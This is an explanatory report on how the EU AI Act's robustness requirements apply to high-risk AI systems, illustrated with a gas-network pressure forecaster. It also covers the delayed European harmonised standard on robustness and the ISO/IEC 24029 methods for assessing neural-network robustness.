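The duty to test high-risk systems comes from Article 9, on risk management. Article 15 does not mention testing. Under Article 9(6), testing must ensure that a high-risk system performs consistently for its intended purpose and complies with the other requirements, including those in Article 15.

Article 9(8) adds the conditions that matter most for a robustness test. The provider may test at any time during development, but must test before the system goes on sale or into service. The European Commission's *Article 9* requires testing against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" that suit the intended purpose.

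The limit must be "prior defined", so the provider cannot choose it to fit the result. If the gas company measured a degradation ratio of 3 and only then set a limit of 3.5, it would break the rule. The Act does not specify how to prove that the limit was set before the test, but a dated test plan would do so.

The Act does not define a probabilistic threshold either. The term most naturally means a limit that includes a probability. For example, requiring the degradation ratio to stay below 2 is an ordinary limit, while requiring it to stay below 2 in at least 95 percent of runs with an injected fault is a probabilistic one, which would allow up to 50 failures in 1,000 runs. A limit closer to the forecaster's purpose would let it miss at most 1 percent of pressures above 5 bar. To check this, the company needs many examples of such pressures, but a well-run network produces few.

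The limit must also fit the rest of Article 9, which requires the provider to identify the risks, reduce them through design as far as technically feasible, add controls for those that remain and inform the user. Under Article 9(5), the remaining risk from each hazard, and from the system as a whole, must be acceptable. A limit on missed pressures is therefore hard to defend unless the company can explain why the leaks that the limit still allows are acceptable. Article 9(7) permits tests in real-world conditions but does not require them.

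### Test data

Article 10 sets standards for training, validation and test data. The data must be relevant, represent the system's operating conditions well enough and contain as few errors and gaps as possible, all "in view of the intended purpose". They must also reflect the geographical and functional setting in which the system will work, as far as the purpose requires. A provider would need some justification for using data from another city's network or data that cover only mild winters. Article 10(2) requires the provider to identify such gaps and consider how to fill them.

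A tester can reconcile the demand for error-free data with a robustness test, which needs errors, by adding faults to a copy of the inputs from a clean record. The true pressures in the original record are known and supply the correct answers, so any rise in the error comes from the added faults. If the original record already contained undetected sensor faults, the clean error would be wrong and so would the degradation ratio. The words "in view of the intended purpose" can be read to allow this approach, because a system meant to work with imperfect sensors needs test inputs with those imperfections.

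### Instructions and technical records

Article 15(3) mentions only accuracy, but Article 13(3) requires the instructions for use to state the levels of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity that the provider has tested and that the user can expect. The instructions must also describe known and foreseeable circumstances that may affect those levels and, when appropriate, give specifications for the input data.

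Useful instructions for the gas forecaster would give the measured effect of one stuck sensor, the longest fault and the number of simultaneous faults tested, and the demand level above which the company had no data. A statement that the forecaster is "robust to sensor faults" would not be enough, because a network operator that buys it from a supplier needs these details to decide when to stop relying on it. If the company developed the forecaster for its own use, its control room would use the same document.

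Annex IV lists the contents of the technical documentation, which the provider must complete before sale or first use. It includes:

- the testing procedures, the main characteristics of the test data and the metrics for accuracy and robustness
- the test logs, and test reports "dated and signed by the responsible persons"
- an explanation of why the performance metrics suit this system
- any trade-offs made in order to meet the requirements
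- the harmonised standards that the provider applied or, where it applied none, a detailed description of its own solutions

A company that reports only MSE for a forecasting model would have to explain why it treats forecasts that are too low the same as forecasts that are too high by the same amount. The signature makes a named person answerable for the result. The provider must keep the documentation for ten years, and market surveillance authorities can demand the test data as well as the report, so they could repeat the calculation. Smaller companies may use a simplified form of the documentation.

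### Monitoring after sale

Article 72 requires the provider to collect and analyse data on the system's performance throughout its lifetime, to check that it still meets the requirements. The plan for this monitoring is part of the technical documentation. Until the July 2026 amendment, the Commission had to adopt a binding template for the plan. It must now publish guidance with a voluntary template by 2 September 2027, three months before the high-risk rules apply to the gas forecaster.

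Forecasting models are easier to monitor than many other AI systems because the true value is soon known. The gas company can compare each forecast with the pressure measured 30 minutes later and calculate the MSE for every month. This comparison doesn't work for warnings, because the control system lowers the pressure when the forecast exceeds 5 bar, and the record then doesn't show whether the predicted rise would have occurred. The company can still identify missed rises, but to identify false alarms it has to estimate what would have happened without the intervention.

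If monitoring gives the provider reason to think that the system no longer complies, Article 20 requires the provider to correct it immediately or, where appropriate, withdraw, disable or recall it. Article 73 also requires providers to report serious incidents, normally within 15 days, or within two days if the system causes a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. Some providers with equivalent duties under other EU laws have less to report under the AI Act.

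### Unclear terms in Article 15

Nolte and colleagues find further problems in the wording of Article 15. One is that the Act regulates systems, while most machine-learning research tests models. Besides the model, the gas company's system includes sensors, a data connection, the software that controls the pressure, and perhaps a filter for implausible readings. Suppose the model alone has a degradation ratio of 3 when a sensor sticks. A filter that detects the flat line and replaces it with an estimate from neighbouring sensors might bring the system's ratio down to 1.2. But a badly adjusted filter might remove a real jump in pressure because it looks like an error, so even a good model would never receive the warning sign.

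Nolte and colleagues conclude that providers should assess each component individually and combine the results, though they acknowledge that the components may depend on one another. Combining separate results may not be enough, because the filter can pass its test by removing outliers while the model passes its test by reacting to them. Article 9(6) requires tests of the high-risk system, so the gas company should also run a test from the sensor input to the pressure command.

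The role of accuracy is also unclear. Researchers often measure robustness by comparing accuracy on undisturbed and disturbed data, and the Act leaves the choice of accuracy metric to the provider. Nolte and colleagues point out that a model may look more robust under one metric than under another. In the gas example, the stuck sensor triples the MSE of the four forecasts, but the mean absolute error, which averages the size of the errors without squaring them, rises only by a factor of 1.5, from 0.10 to 0.15 bar. If the limit were a factor of 2, the forecaster would fail on MSE and pass on mean absolute error. The number of missed dangerous pressures would be zero with or without the stuck sensor, because none of the four true pressures exceeded 5 bar.

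Article 15(1) also does not define "consistently". Nolte and colleagues note that researchers often measure the variability of performance by its variance, which shows how far a metric strays from its average over time. A low variance could count as consistent performance, but it does not guarantee good performance. If the gas forecaster's monthly MSE alternates between 0.010 and 0.020, it varies more than that of a forecaster with an MSE of 0.030 every month, but it is lower in every month. A consistency requirement therefore also needs a limit on the error itself, and the provider must decide whether a predictable increase in error every winter is acceptable.

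"Lifecycle" may mean the same as "lifetime", the word in Article 12 on record-keeping, or it may also include design, development and decommissioning. The Act does not apply to development and testing before a system is sold or used, except for tests in real-world conditions. An early version of the forecaster can therefore perform badly without breaching the Act while the gas company works only with recorded data, but the exemption does not cover a trial in which the forecaster controls real valves. Nolte and colleagues suggest that the broader word may still encourage providers to consider robustness during design rather than waiting until just before sale.

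The hardest of these questions is how robust a system must be. Paragraph 1 requires an "appropriate" level, while paragraph 4 requires a system to be "as resilient as possible", which sounds stricter. Nolte and colleagues read paragraph 1 as the general principle and paragraph 4 as its specific form for robustness, so the appropriate level is the highest possible. They qualify this by citing Articles 8 and 9, under which the provider considers the system's purpose and the state of the art, balances the requirements against each other, and may leave an acceptable risk.

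They also observe that paragraph 5 requires systems only to be "resilient" against attacks. They think the standard is higher for accidental faults because the provider has more control over faults than over attacks. This is convincing for a stuck sensor, since the company chooses and maintains its sensors, but less so for a sudden change in gas demand, which the company may be no more able to control than an attack.

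### Whether the missing thresholds are a defect

None of these articles sets a numerical requirement for robustness. Tamponi and colleagues criticise Article 15 for setting general objectives without "parameters, metrics, or acceptability thresholds", and fear that providers will make arbitrary choices and comply only superficially. Two operators of almost identical gas networks could set limits of 1.5 and 5 for the degradation ratio, and both could test properly and approve their own systems under the internal control procedure.

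The other reading is that legislators left the number out on purpose. Teichmann (2026), in *Risk, Reasonableness and Residual Harm under the EU AI Act*, interprets "appropriate" as "proportionate", so greater danger requires stronger measures. He connects this to the safety engineering principle ALARP ("as low as reasonably practicable"), under which a company keeps reducing a risk until the next measure would cost grossly more than the improvement is worth. Under this principle, the gas network's operator would clearly have to add a second sensor at the critical point, but probably would not have to replace every pipe sensor with three to prevent a failure expected once in many thousands of years.

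Teichmann applies this to an AI system that balances the load on a power grid, where a rare condition could still cause a blackout after the provider has taken all the usual measures. The remaining risk is not acceptable if operators of similar systems have solved the problem, but the provider can argue that the risk is acceptable if nobody yet knows how to solve it. The limit therefore becomes stricter as methods improve, whereas a numerical limit in the Act would have to be amended.

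The wording of Article 9(8) supports the view that the omission was deliberate. It requires thresholds tied to each system's intended purpose, so the legislators evidently expected providers to set them. But the Act does not mention ALARP, and Article 9(5) requires risk reduction "as far as technically feasible", without mentioning cost. A gas company that rejected a feasible safeguard only because of its price would have to justify the decision under the more general wording about balance and appropriateness.

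The two sides disagree less than they seem to. Tamponi and colleagues accept that the tolerable loss of performance depends on the setting and should be smaller where the risk is higher. They ask providers to specify "robustness of what", meaning the aspect of performance that must stay stable, and "robustness to what", meaning the disturbances the system must withstand. For the gas forecaster, the first could be detecting pressures above 5 bar and the second a single stuck sensor. They complain that providers have little guidance on turning such a description into a test and a limit.

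The legislators had good reason to leave a numerical threshold for robustness out of the Act, because a single number for gas networks, lifts and medical devices would make little sense. But the Act also lacks a method for deriving a threshold from the risk, and the state of the art is a weak guide where an industry has no established tests. Article 96 requires the Commission to issue guidelines on applying Articles 8 to 15, which could help.

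Spain's AI supervisory agency has already published a non-binding guide (AESIA, 2025), which recommends six steps: set robustness goals and metrics, plan experiments, run them, analyse the results, interpret them and decide whether the system is robust enough. If it is not, the provider returns to an earlier step and repeats the process until the system meets the goals. Under the guide, the provider chooses which metrics to use.

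The guide lists changing the metrics and rethinking the experiments among the remedies for a poor result. When repeating the process, a provider could keep changing the test until the system passes, which would defeat the purpose of defining metrics beforehand. The guide does not address this risk at that point. The gas company can avoid it by recording each version of the test and using fresh data for the final one.

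### Fines

Article 99, which sets the penalties, covers Article 15 indirectly by listing Article 16, which obliges providers to ensure that their systems meet Articles 8 to 15. Breaches can lead to a fine of up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For a gas company with a turnover of €800 million, the maximum would be €24 million. The same maximum applies to missing test reports, because technical documentation is also one of the requirements, so an authority can impose a fine even if no gas leak has occurred.

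A company that gives authorities incorrect, incomplete or misleading information in reply to a request risks a separate fine of up to €7.5 million or 1 percent of turnover. A test report that omits failed runs could fall under this rule. A separate provision covers the size of fines for small and medium-sized companies. Member states write the detailed rules and may also provide for warnings and other non-monetary measures. All penalties must be proportionate, so the maximum fines do not indicate what a typical breach would cost.

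### What the Act fixes and what it leaves open

| Subject | Fixed in the Act | Left to the provider |
|---|---|---|
| Metric | Defined before the test, suited to the purpose and justified in the documentation | MSE, degradation ratio, missed dangerous pressures or another measure |
| Limit | Defined before the test and probabilistic; the remaining risk must be acceptable | The number and the probability |
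| Disturbances | Errors, faults and inconsistencies, and other reasonably foreseeable risks | Which sensors fail, how many at once and for how long; which changes in demand to include |
| Attacks | Resilience against unauthorised third parties | Which attacks are relevant and how to simulate them |
| Test data | Relevant, sufficiently representative and as complete and free of errors as possible | Which years to use and whether to add simulated data |
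| Protective measures | Technical and organisational measures | Redundancy, a backup, a fail-safe plan or another solution |
| Timing | Tests before sale or first use, then monitoring throughout the lifetime | How often to repeat the tests and what triggers a new one |
| Records | Signed and dated test reports, kept for ten years | The design of the reports, apart from the simplified form for smaller companies |
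| Instructions for use | Expected accuracy and robustness, and circumstances that may reduce them | How to express robustness so that operators can act on it |

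## The unfinished European standard on robustness

Under the AI Act, the provider of a high-risk forecasting model must choose its own robustness test, and a harmonised standard should help it choose. As of December 2026, no such standard exists. CEN and CENELEC missed their deadlines in April and August 2025. They did not start a separate project on robustness until August 2026, 16 months before the high-risk rules apply to the gas forecaster.

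### The Commission's request

The Commission requested the standards in May 2023, when the Act was still a proposal. The request, M/593, covered ten subjects. In September 2024 CEN and CENELEC reported significant delays, and the Commission later replaced M/593 with a request that reflects the final text of the Act. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision of 23.6.2025 on a standardisation request* (2025) gave the two bodies until 31 August 2025, just under ten weeks.

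The Commission's request lists accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity separately, although all three requirements come from Article 15. Its instructions on accuracy are fairly detailed. The standard must require providers to select, declare and reliably measure suitable metrics and levels, and where justified it must offer metrics for particular kinds of AI system. On robustness, the Commission wrote only that the specifications must "comprehensively cover all elements referred to in Article 15(4)".

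Article 15(4) does not clearly cover real changes in demand, but Recital 75 does, and the Commission instructs the drafters to take the Act's recitals fully into account. A standard that dealt only with broken sensors would probably not satisfy the Commission's request.

For all ten subjects, the standards must include, where applicable, test methods and "objectively verifiable criteria" for assessing compliance. They must also take account of the state of the art, which the Commission defines as accepted good practice. This need not include research at an experimental stage, so the drafters could leave out a promising new way of injecting sensor faults until industry has adopted it.

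The request expires on 28 February 2027. The robustness standard is unlikely to be ready by then, so the Commission will probably have to extend or replace the request again.

### One draft becomes five

JTC 21, the joint committee on AI that CEN and CENELEC set up in 2021, is responsible for drafting the standard. The European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2024) reports that in 2024 the committee declined to develop the standards on risk management and trustworthiness with the international bodies ISO and IEC, citing the particular European context.

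The draft European standard prEN 18229, the AI trustworthiness framework, at first covered five subjects: logging, transparency, human oversight, accuracy and robustness. The committee sent a working draft to national experts on 12 November 2024, as one of its contributors reported in StandICT.eu's *Provide comments on WD prEN AI Trustworthiness Framework* (2024).

JTC 21 then split the document in two, with accuracy and robustness together in Part 2. The German standards body, DIN, gives 15 May 2025 as the start date for Part 2, and the catalogue of the Serbian standards body, ISS, shows that a comment period on the joint draft closed on 6 January 2026. In March 2026, according to ISS, a new Part 3 combined transparency with human oversight, but by the end of May it covered only human oversight. On 4 August the committee registered separate projects for accuracy and robustness. The entry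 for Part 5 in DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* gives a start date and a responsible working group but no draft.

| Part of prEN 18229 | Earlier subject | Present subject | Latest recorded step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Logging, transparency and human oversight | Logging | Submitted for public comment on 28 May 2026 |
| 2 | Accuracy and robustness | Transparency | German edition of the draft dated January 2027 |
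| 3 | Transparency and human oversight | Human oversight | German comment period until 7 October 2026 |
| 4 | None | Accuracy | Project registered on 4 August 2026 |
| 5 | None | Robustness | Project registered on 4 August 2026 |

National catalogues have not been updated to reflect these changes. DIN still lists Part 2 as "Accuracy and robustness", although the abstract below that title describes a standard on transparency. StandICT.eu uses the new title. A gas company that ordered Part 2 for its robustness clauses would probably receive a text about transparency.

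Work on cybersecurity, the remaining subject of Article 15, is further ahead. The draft standard, CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), went out for comment in May 2026. On 21 October, the European Parliamentary Research Service described every standard except the one on quality management as still under development.

### The remaining steps

Once a standard has been drafted, it goes to enquiry, where national standards bodies and other interested parties comment on the text. A formal vote normally follows. In October 2025 CEN and CENELEC decided that AI standards could skip this vote if the enquiry is positive. According to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025), the committee then deals with the comments only in the next version. If the robustness standard takes this route and a gas operator points out that the draft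 ignores simultaneous sensor failures, the first published version may still ignore them. CEN and CENELEC call the measure exceptional and temporary, and stress that the enquiry stays open to all national members and stakeholders.

In late October 2025, the enquiry on the quality management standard was still a few weeks away. The Official Journal cited the finished text on 14 October 2026, a little under a year later. At the same pace, the enquiry on the robustness standard would have to begin around the end of 2026 for the Official Journal to cite that standard by 2 December 2027. Skipping the vote could save some time, but the committee first needs a draft.

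### What the robustness standard is likely to require

The public catalogue entries contain abstracts but not the text of the clauses, and the entry for Part 5, on robustness, has no abstract. StandICT.eu lists the scope of Part 4, on accuracy, as terminology, concepts, requirements and guidance, "not specific to any particular sector". The parts on logging, transparency and human oversight have similar scopes, so the robustness part probably will too.

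According to the 2024 JRC brief, such a text should set out how providers choose robustness measures, and under which technical conditions and in which environments they measure, monitor and report the results. For the gas forecaster, a clause like this might require the company to list its sensors' past faults, test each one on recorded data from every season, and report the clean error next to the fault-time error, while still letting the company choose the acceptable error.

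The JRC also warns against requirements that are too abstract or open. A clause such as "The provider shall use suitable tests" would add nothing to the Act. A clause is useful only if two assessors reading the same test report would reach the same conclusion about whether the provider has complied.

### Whether one standard can set numerical limits

Supporters of numerical limits can cite the Commission's demand for objectively verifiable criteria. A standard that again left every limit to the provider would do little to address the criticism by Tamponi and colleagues that the Act lacks acceptability thresholds. A fixed limit would also stop two operators of similar gas networks from approving very different systems.

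The JRC doubts that standards can set thresholds for every system. The Commission acknowledges in its request that the standards cannot always account for each intended purpose, and asks instead for at least a range of technical solutions for manufacturers to choose from.

The gas example supports the sceptics. Suppose a standard limited the degradation ratio to 2 for every forecasting model. Doubling the MSE would raise the gas forecaster's typical error from about 0.12 to about 0.17 bar. Both errors are small in a network that runs 1 bar below its pressure limit, but in one that runs only 0.1 bar below it, the forecaster is inadequate even before a sensor fails. The forecaster could meet the standard in both networks, because the ratio does not depend on how close a network runs to its pressure limit.

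The dispute is partly about what an assessor is supposed to verify. An assessor can objectively verify whether a provider tested the required faults and justified its limit in writing, and a standard for all sectors can demand both. Such a standard could also set numbers for the test rather than the result, such as a minimum number of runs or a confidence level. It cannot settle whether the forecaster is safe enough, because that depends on the network.

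Limits on the error itself would fit better in a standard for one sector. The Commission allows the committee to write such specifications, but does not specifically instruct it to do so for robustness in the request. The JRC mentions accuracy standards being prepared for language processing and computer vision, but none for industrial forecasting.

### Risk management and the provider's own limit

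A provider could derive a limit from its risk assessment. The draft standard on that subject, CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026; prEN 18228), is public and went to enquiry in May 2026. It follows the tradition of product safety, so it covers harm to people rather than risks to the company that uses the system.

The draft requires providers to establish objective criteria for acceptable risk "but does not specify acceptable risk levels". It defines risk by the probability and severity of harm. Providers need criteria for the risk remaining from each hazard and for the overall remaining risk, and they check the system against these criteria after adding safeguards.

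Suppose the pressure in the gas network rises above 5 bar twice a year, and the company decides it can accept one missed rise in 50 years. About 100 rises would occur in that time, so the forecaster may miss at most 1 percent of them. The draft does not supply the 50-year figure, so the company has to defend its choice. An annex covers the evidence for such choices.

A separate chapter covers testing, with clauses on the test plan, tests in real-world conditions, monitoring and reporting. The draft defines a test plan as a detailed description of the objectives and the means and schedule for achieving them. A note adds that the plan is a written document in the risk management file. Such a document would help a provider prove that it set its limit before the test, as Article 9(8) of the Act requires.

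Even this draft describes Part 1 of the trustworthiness framework as covering logging, transparency and human oversight, although the committee has since reduced that part to logging in the reorganisation.

### The quality management standard

CEN and CENELEC adopted EN 18286, the quality management standard for AI providers, on 12 July 2026, and the Commission cited it in the Official Journal on 14 October through Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2274 (Digital Policy Alert, *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*).

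EN 18286 changes rather little for robustness, although CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) describes it as a standard that "changes everything". In the Commission's request, quality management corresponds to Article 17, which requires providers to have organised procedures, including procedures for testing. The gas company can follow EN 18286 to show that it plans its tests, assigns responsibility for them and keeps the records, even if its forecaster's error rises ninefold when one sensor sticks. The presumption of conformity for quality management does not establish whether that forecaster satisfies Article 15.

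### Benchmarks under Article 15(2)

Tests could also come from Article 15(2), which requires the Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods, in cooperation with stakeholders such as metrology (measurement science) institutes. The provision sets no deadline and does not oblige the Commission to produce a benchmark or providers to use one.

The unfinished European standard on robustness has so far contributed little that a forecasting provider could use. The specifications in the 2025 request are tied to paragraphs 1, 3, 4 and 5 of Article 15 but not to paragraph 2, so the standards bodies have no instruction to develop benchmarks under that paragraph. Neither the request nor the JRC brief specifies a benchmark for industrial forecasting. The available tests with injected sensor faults come from research papers, such as the one by Windmann and colleagues.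 Providers can use these tests, but the tests have no special legal status.

### Criticism of the drafting process

In July 2025, Corporate Europe Observatory, which monitors lobbying, complained about the Commission's oversight of the AI standards to the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration in EU institutions. The organisation argued that a few large companies dominate the work on the standards. It also argued that the drafting should meet the openness requirements for lawmaking, because the Court of Justice treated harmonised standards as part of EU law in its 2016 *James Elliott Construction* judgment. It wanted the Commission to publish the experts' affiliations, make consultants name their clients and release the minutes of committee meetings.

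These demands matter for robustness because the committee decides which faults a test must include and how much freedom the provider keeps. A supplier whose model would have to pass the tests has an interest in a lenient standard, and outsiders cannot judge suppliers' influence without knowing who employs the committee's experts. But suppliers also know best how their models fail, so a committee without them might write tests that miss common faults.

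In its reply to the Ombudsman, the European Commission described standardisation as a private, consensus-based activity and said it has no power to interfere in the technical content. It had earlier told the complainant that it holds no documents showing the experts' affiliations. The Commission pointed instead to its own supervision. Seven officials observe the committee's work, and about a dozen reviewed all the drafts in February 2025. The Commission will assess each finished standard before citing it, and Parliament or a member state can object afterwards.

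This supervision can detect a standard that contradicts the Act, but it is less effective against a lenient one, because the Act does not set the limits. The Commission could still refuse to cite a robustness standard that lacks verifiable criteria, since its request requires them.

The European Ombudsman (2026) closed the case on 25 November without finding maladministration. Two days later, the Ombudsman still called for more openness in *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026). The Commission has also proposed a regulation to replace the 2012 law on European standardisation, which governs transparency and participation in this work. Adach (2026), in *Revision of Standardisation Regulation 1025/2012*, welcomed the proposal on behalf of OpenForum Europe, a think tank that promotes open technology.

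### What a provider can do in the meantime

A provider that waits for the Commission to adopt common specifications cannot count on having them before December 2027. Under Article 41, common specifications give the same presumption of conformity as a harmonised standard. One possible ground for adopting them is that the standards bodies have missed the deadline in the Commission's request, which they have. However, the Commission may adopt them only if the Official Journal also cites no standard for the requirements in question and the Commission does not expect a citation within a reasonable period. The new robustness project gives the Commission a reason to keep waiting.

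The gas company can also proceed without either and justify its own tests, because internal control does not depend on harmonised standards. It can base its test plan on the draft prEN 18228, but it should not advertise compliance with it, because the draft carries a warning that it may change without notice and is not a European Standard. The company would also be wise to save the inputs and forecasts from every test run, so that it can recalculate the results without repeating the tests if the final standard prescribes mean absolute error instead of MSE.

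International documents such as the ISO/IEC 24029 series can supply part of the method. Following them gives no presumption of conformity, but the work may still be useful, because the JRC expects the European standard to build on techniques that ISO and IEC have already covered. The Commission allows the standard to do so only where the international text is compatible with the purpose and approach of the Act.

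## ISO/IEC 24029: three ways to assess the robustness of a neural network

ISO/IEC 24029 is an international series on assessing the robustness of neural networks, developed by the joint AI subcommittee of ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC).

### Legal weight and current stage

Part 1, ISO/IEC's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) — Assessment of the robustness of neural networks* (2021), is a technical report that surveys existing methods and contains no requirements. Part 2, published in 2023 under the same main title, is an International Standard on formal methods, which use mathematical proof. Its requirements bind only companies that choose to follow the standard or promise to do so in a contract.

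Part 3, on statistical methods, was still a draft in 2026. ISO/IEC's draft (2025) is dated 8 December 2025, and BSI (2026), the British standards body, published it for comment on 2 February. According to ISO/IEC's entry in the Serbian catalogue, voting closed on 28 April and the project was still at that stage (40.60). A draft needs approval from at least 75 percent of the national bodies that vote, and a second vote on a final draft follows. ISO's August update (2026) did not list Part 3 among the final drafts circulated in July or the standards published that month.

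CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2023) adopts Part 1 unchanged, so it is still only a technical report and gives no presumption of conformity. CEN-CENELEC's AI committee also worked with ISO on Part 2 and planned an identical European version. The last step listed in the catalogue entry for that version, CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence (AI)*, dates from January 2023, seven months before the international text appeared.

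### From a goal to a decision

ISO/IEC 24029-1 defines a robust system as one that can "maintain its level of performance under any circumstances". These circumstances include hardware failures as well as unusual inputs. Nobody can test a forecaster under every possible circumstance, so the provider has to name the ones that matter. ISO/IEC gives robustness to inputs unlike the training data as an example of a goal that is too vague. A network may handle some of these inputs perfectly and fail on others. The gas company could instead aim to keep the degradation ratio below 2 when any one of its 20 sensors sticks for up to an hour. It would also need a limit on the clean error.

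The workflow in Part 1 has the same six steps that AESIA later recommended in its Spanish guide. The second step produces a testing protocol, which sets out the reasons for the tests, their design, the planned analysis and the record-keeping. For more detail, ISO/IEC refers readers to the definition of a clinical investigation plan, the document that governs a trial of a medical device. The tester also selects edge cases in this step. For the gas forecaster, these could be the coldest night on record and a sensor that sticks just before the pressure rises.

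ISO/IEC divides the methods into three families and expects testers to combine them, because each covers only some aspects of robustness.

| Family | A question it can answer about the gas forecaster | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Statistical | How much does the MSE rise over 1,000 test windows when a sensor sticks? | No guarantee for other windows |
| Formal | Can reading errors of up to 0.02 bar ever move the forecast by more than 0.1 bar? | Often inconclusive for large networks and large errors |
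| Empirical | Does the forecaster work acceptably on the real network for a whole winter? | Partly subjective and hard to repeat |

### Statistical methods

Statistical methods measure a model's performance on many test inputs and compare the results under normal and changed conditions, for example with the degradation ratio.

Besides the test data and the metric, the tester has to choose the model's settings. The gas company might train its forecaster on a large computer and then round the model's internal numbers so that it fits on a small controller beside a valve. The draft of Part 3 recommends checking robustness again after such a change. The tester also needs a statistical test to decide whether the result meets the goal.

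Part 1 has separate performance measures for classification and for "interpolation", the heading that covers models with numerical outputs. Common measures for such models include the root mean square error, the largest single error and the correlation between true and predicted values. For the four gas forecasts in the first section, they give these results:

| Measure | All sensors working | One sensor stuck |
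|---|---|---|
| Root mean square error | 0.12 bar | 0.21 bar |
| Largest error | 0.2 bar | 0.4 bar |
| Correlation | 0.32 | −0.40 |

Four forecasts are too few for a meaningful correlation, but they show how differently the measures can change. The root mean square error rises by a factor of 1.7 and the largest error doubles, while the correlation changes sign. Correlation also does not detect constant errors. A model whose forecasts are always 1 bar too low has a perfect correlation of 1, although it would miss every dangerous pressure between 5 and 6 bar. The largest error is more relevant to a safety engineer, but it tends to grow with the number of windows tested, so a limit on it makes sense only if the number of windows is fixed.

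### Thresholds in the draft of Part 3

Under the draft of Part 3, a provider must set its threshold before the assessment and justify the choice, which is close to what Article 9(8) of the AI Act requires. The draft contains no numerical thresholds. A provider that has no threshold at the start may set one during development, after measuring the model's baseline performance. This is compatible with Article 9(8) as long as the provider fixes the threshold before the final test.

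One way to decide whether a network is robust enough is to limit the drop in its performance. When a sensor sticks in the gas network, the forecaster's MSE rises by 0.030 bar squared, from 0.015 to 0.045. Limiting this increase can favour a different model than limiting the degradation ratio. Suppose a second forecaster's MSE rises from 0.002 to 0.010 with the same fault. Its degradation ratio is 5, worse than the first forecaster's 3, but its MSE increases by only 0.008 and remains lower than the first forecaster's MSE without the fault.

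Another option is to limit the failure rate. The gas company could freeze one sensor in each of 1,000 windows and count how often the forecast moves by more than 0.15 bar. If this happens 40 times, the failure rate is 4 percent, and the forecaster passes if the company's limit is 5 percent. Because this test compares the forecasts with and without the frozen sensor, it works even where nobody knows the true pressure, but it cannot detect when both forecasts are wrong.

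For rare failures, ISO/IEC describes methods that estimate the probability of a violation. If one random fault in a million caused a serious error, a tester who drew faults at random would need millions of runs to find a few. Multi-level splitting estimates the probability in stages. Suppose one fault in 100 moves the forecast by more than 0.1 bar. The tester generates new faults similar to these and finds that one in 100 moves it by more than 0.2 bar. The tester then generates faults similar to those, and one in 100 exceeds 0.3 bar. The estimated probability of exceeding 0.3 bar is 1/100 × 1/100 × 1/100, or one in a million, after perhaps a few thousand runs per stage. The estimate still depends on how realistic the random faults are.

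The draft also covers two more theoretical measures. One estimates the smallest change to an input that alters a network's decision, and the other measures how sharply the surface formed by the network's outputs curves. ISO/IEC recommends both only for comparing models, so neither is suitable as a pass/fail criterion.

### Inside and outside the intended domain

A provider that follows the draft must state whether it is testing robustness inside or outside the intended domain, the set of inputs it designed the system for. In one of ISO/IEC's examples, a speech recogniser is designed for the German spoken in Germany, so noise from a cheap microphone is inside the domain and an Austrian speaker is outside it. By analogy, a stuck sensor is inside the gas forecaster's domain, and the demand pattern of a new power station is outside it.

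Inputs also count as outside the domain when familiar conditions occur in unusual proportions. Suppose the gas forecaster has an MSE of 0.010 on mild days and 0.060 on very cold ones. If 10 percent of days are very cold, the overall MSE is 0.9 × 0.010 + 0.1 × 0.060 = 0.015. In a winter with 30 percent very cold days, it rises to 0.025, even though every sensor works and the model has seen such days before. A company that reports only the overall MSE would not know what caused the increase.

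The draft is inconsistent on this point, because it also covers shifts in the data distribution under the heading of robustness inside the domain. The gas company would do best to describe each test condition in its documentation instead of relying on the label.

The two kinds of test need different data. For a stuck sensor, the company can use pairs of windows that are identical except for the fault. For the power station, it needs two separate datasets, for example from the years before and after a similar plant joined another network. These datasets must differ mainly in the change under study. If the later period also had a much colder winter, the comparison would mix the effects of the plant and the weather.

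The provider must test each disturbance separately where possible, and must also test "meaningful combinations". With 20 sensors, two can fail together in 190 ways and three in 1,140. The draft does not define a meaningful combination, but the failure of two sensors that share a power supply would be an obvious choice.

The draft also allows organisational measures to provide robustness. If the gas company relies on an operator to take over when the inputs look wrong, it can test how reliably the system detects the problem and raises the alarm. The forecast is then allowed to be poor during a fault, as long as the handover works.

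### Empirical methods

Empirical methods rely on experiments, observation and expert judgement. In Part 1, ISO/IEC lists field trials, a posteriori testing and benchmarking. It separates these from statistical methods because empirical methods can involve subjective assessments, so a second team may not get the same result.

A field trial tests the system in the setting for which the provider intends it. The gas company could run its forecaster alongside the existing controls for a winter without letting it move any valves. Engineers might discover faults that nobody thought to simulate, such as a maintenance crew swapping the cables of two sensors. But pressures above 5 bar are rare, so a successful trial would give little evidence about the failures that matter most.

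In a posteriori testing, people judge the system's outputs after it has produced them. For example, engineers could review the forecasts from the ten most unusual days and decide whether the system reacted acceptably. Benchmarks let a company compare several models on the same task, although a model that performs well on another network's data may not do so on data from the company's own network.

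### What a formal method can prove

Testing shows how a network behaves only on the windows tested, while a formal method covers every input in a chosen region. Part 2 of ISO/IEC 24029 describes the procedure. The analyst writes the network as a mathematical function, states the requirement as a formula and applies a method that checks whether the network meets it. The result is a proof, a counterexample (a specific input for which the network violates the requirement) or no conclusion.

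Part 2 covers four properties:

- Stability is the extent to which the output stays the same when the inputs vary within the region. For a numerical output, the requirement can be a maximum deviation.
- Sensitivity is the extent to which the output varies when the inputs change.
- Relevance ranks the inputs by their influence on the output. If a temperature sensor in another district dominated the pressure forecast, an engineer would have reason to doubt the model.
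- Reachability concerns a system that acts on the network's outputs, and whether its actions can lead to certain states, such as a pressure above 5 bar.

In a note on sensitivity, ISO/IEC adds that a more sensitive network is less likely to change its output when the inputs change in an informative way. This contradicts the definition and is probably a drafting error.

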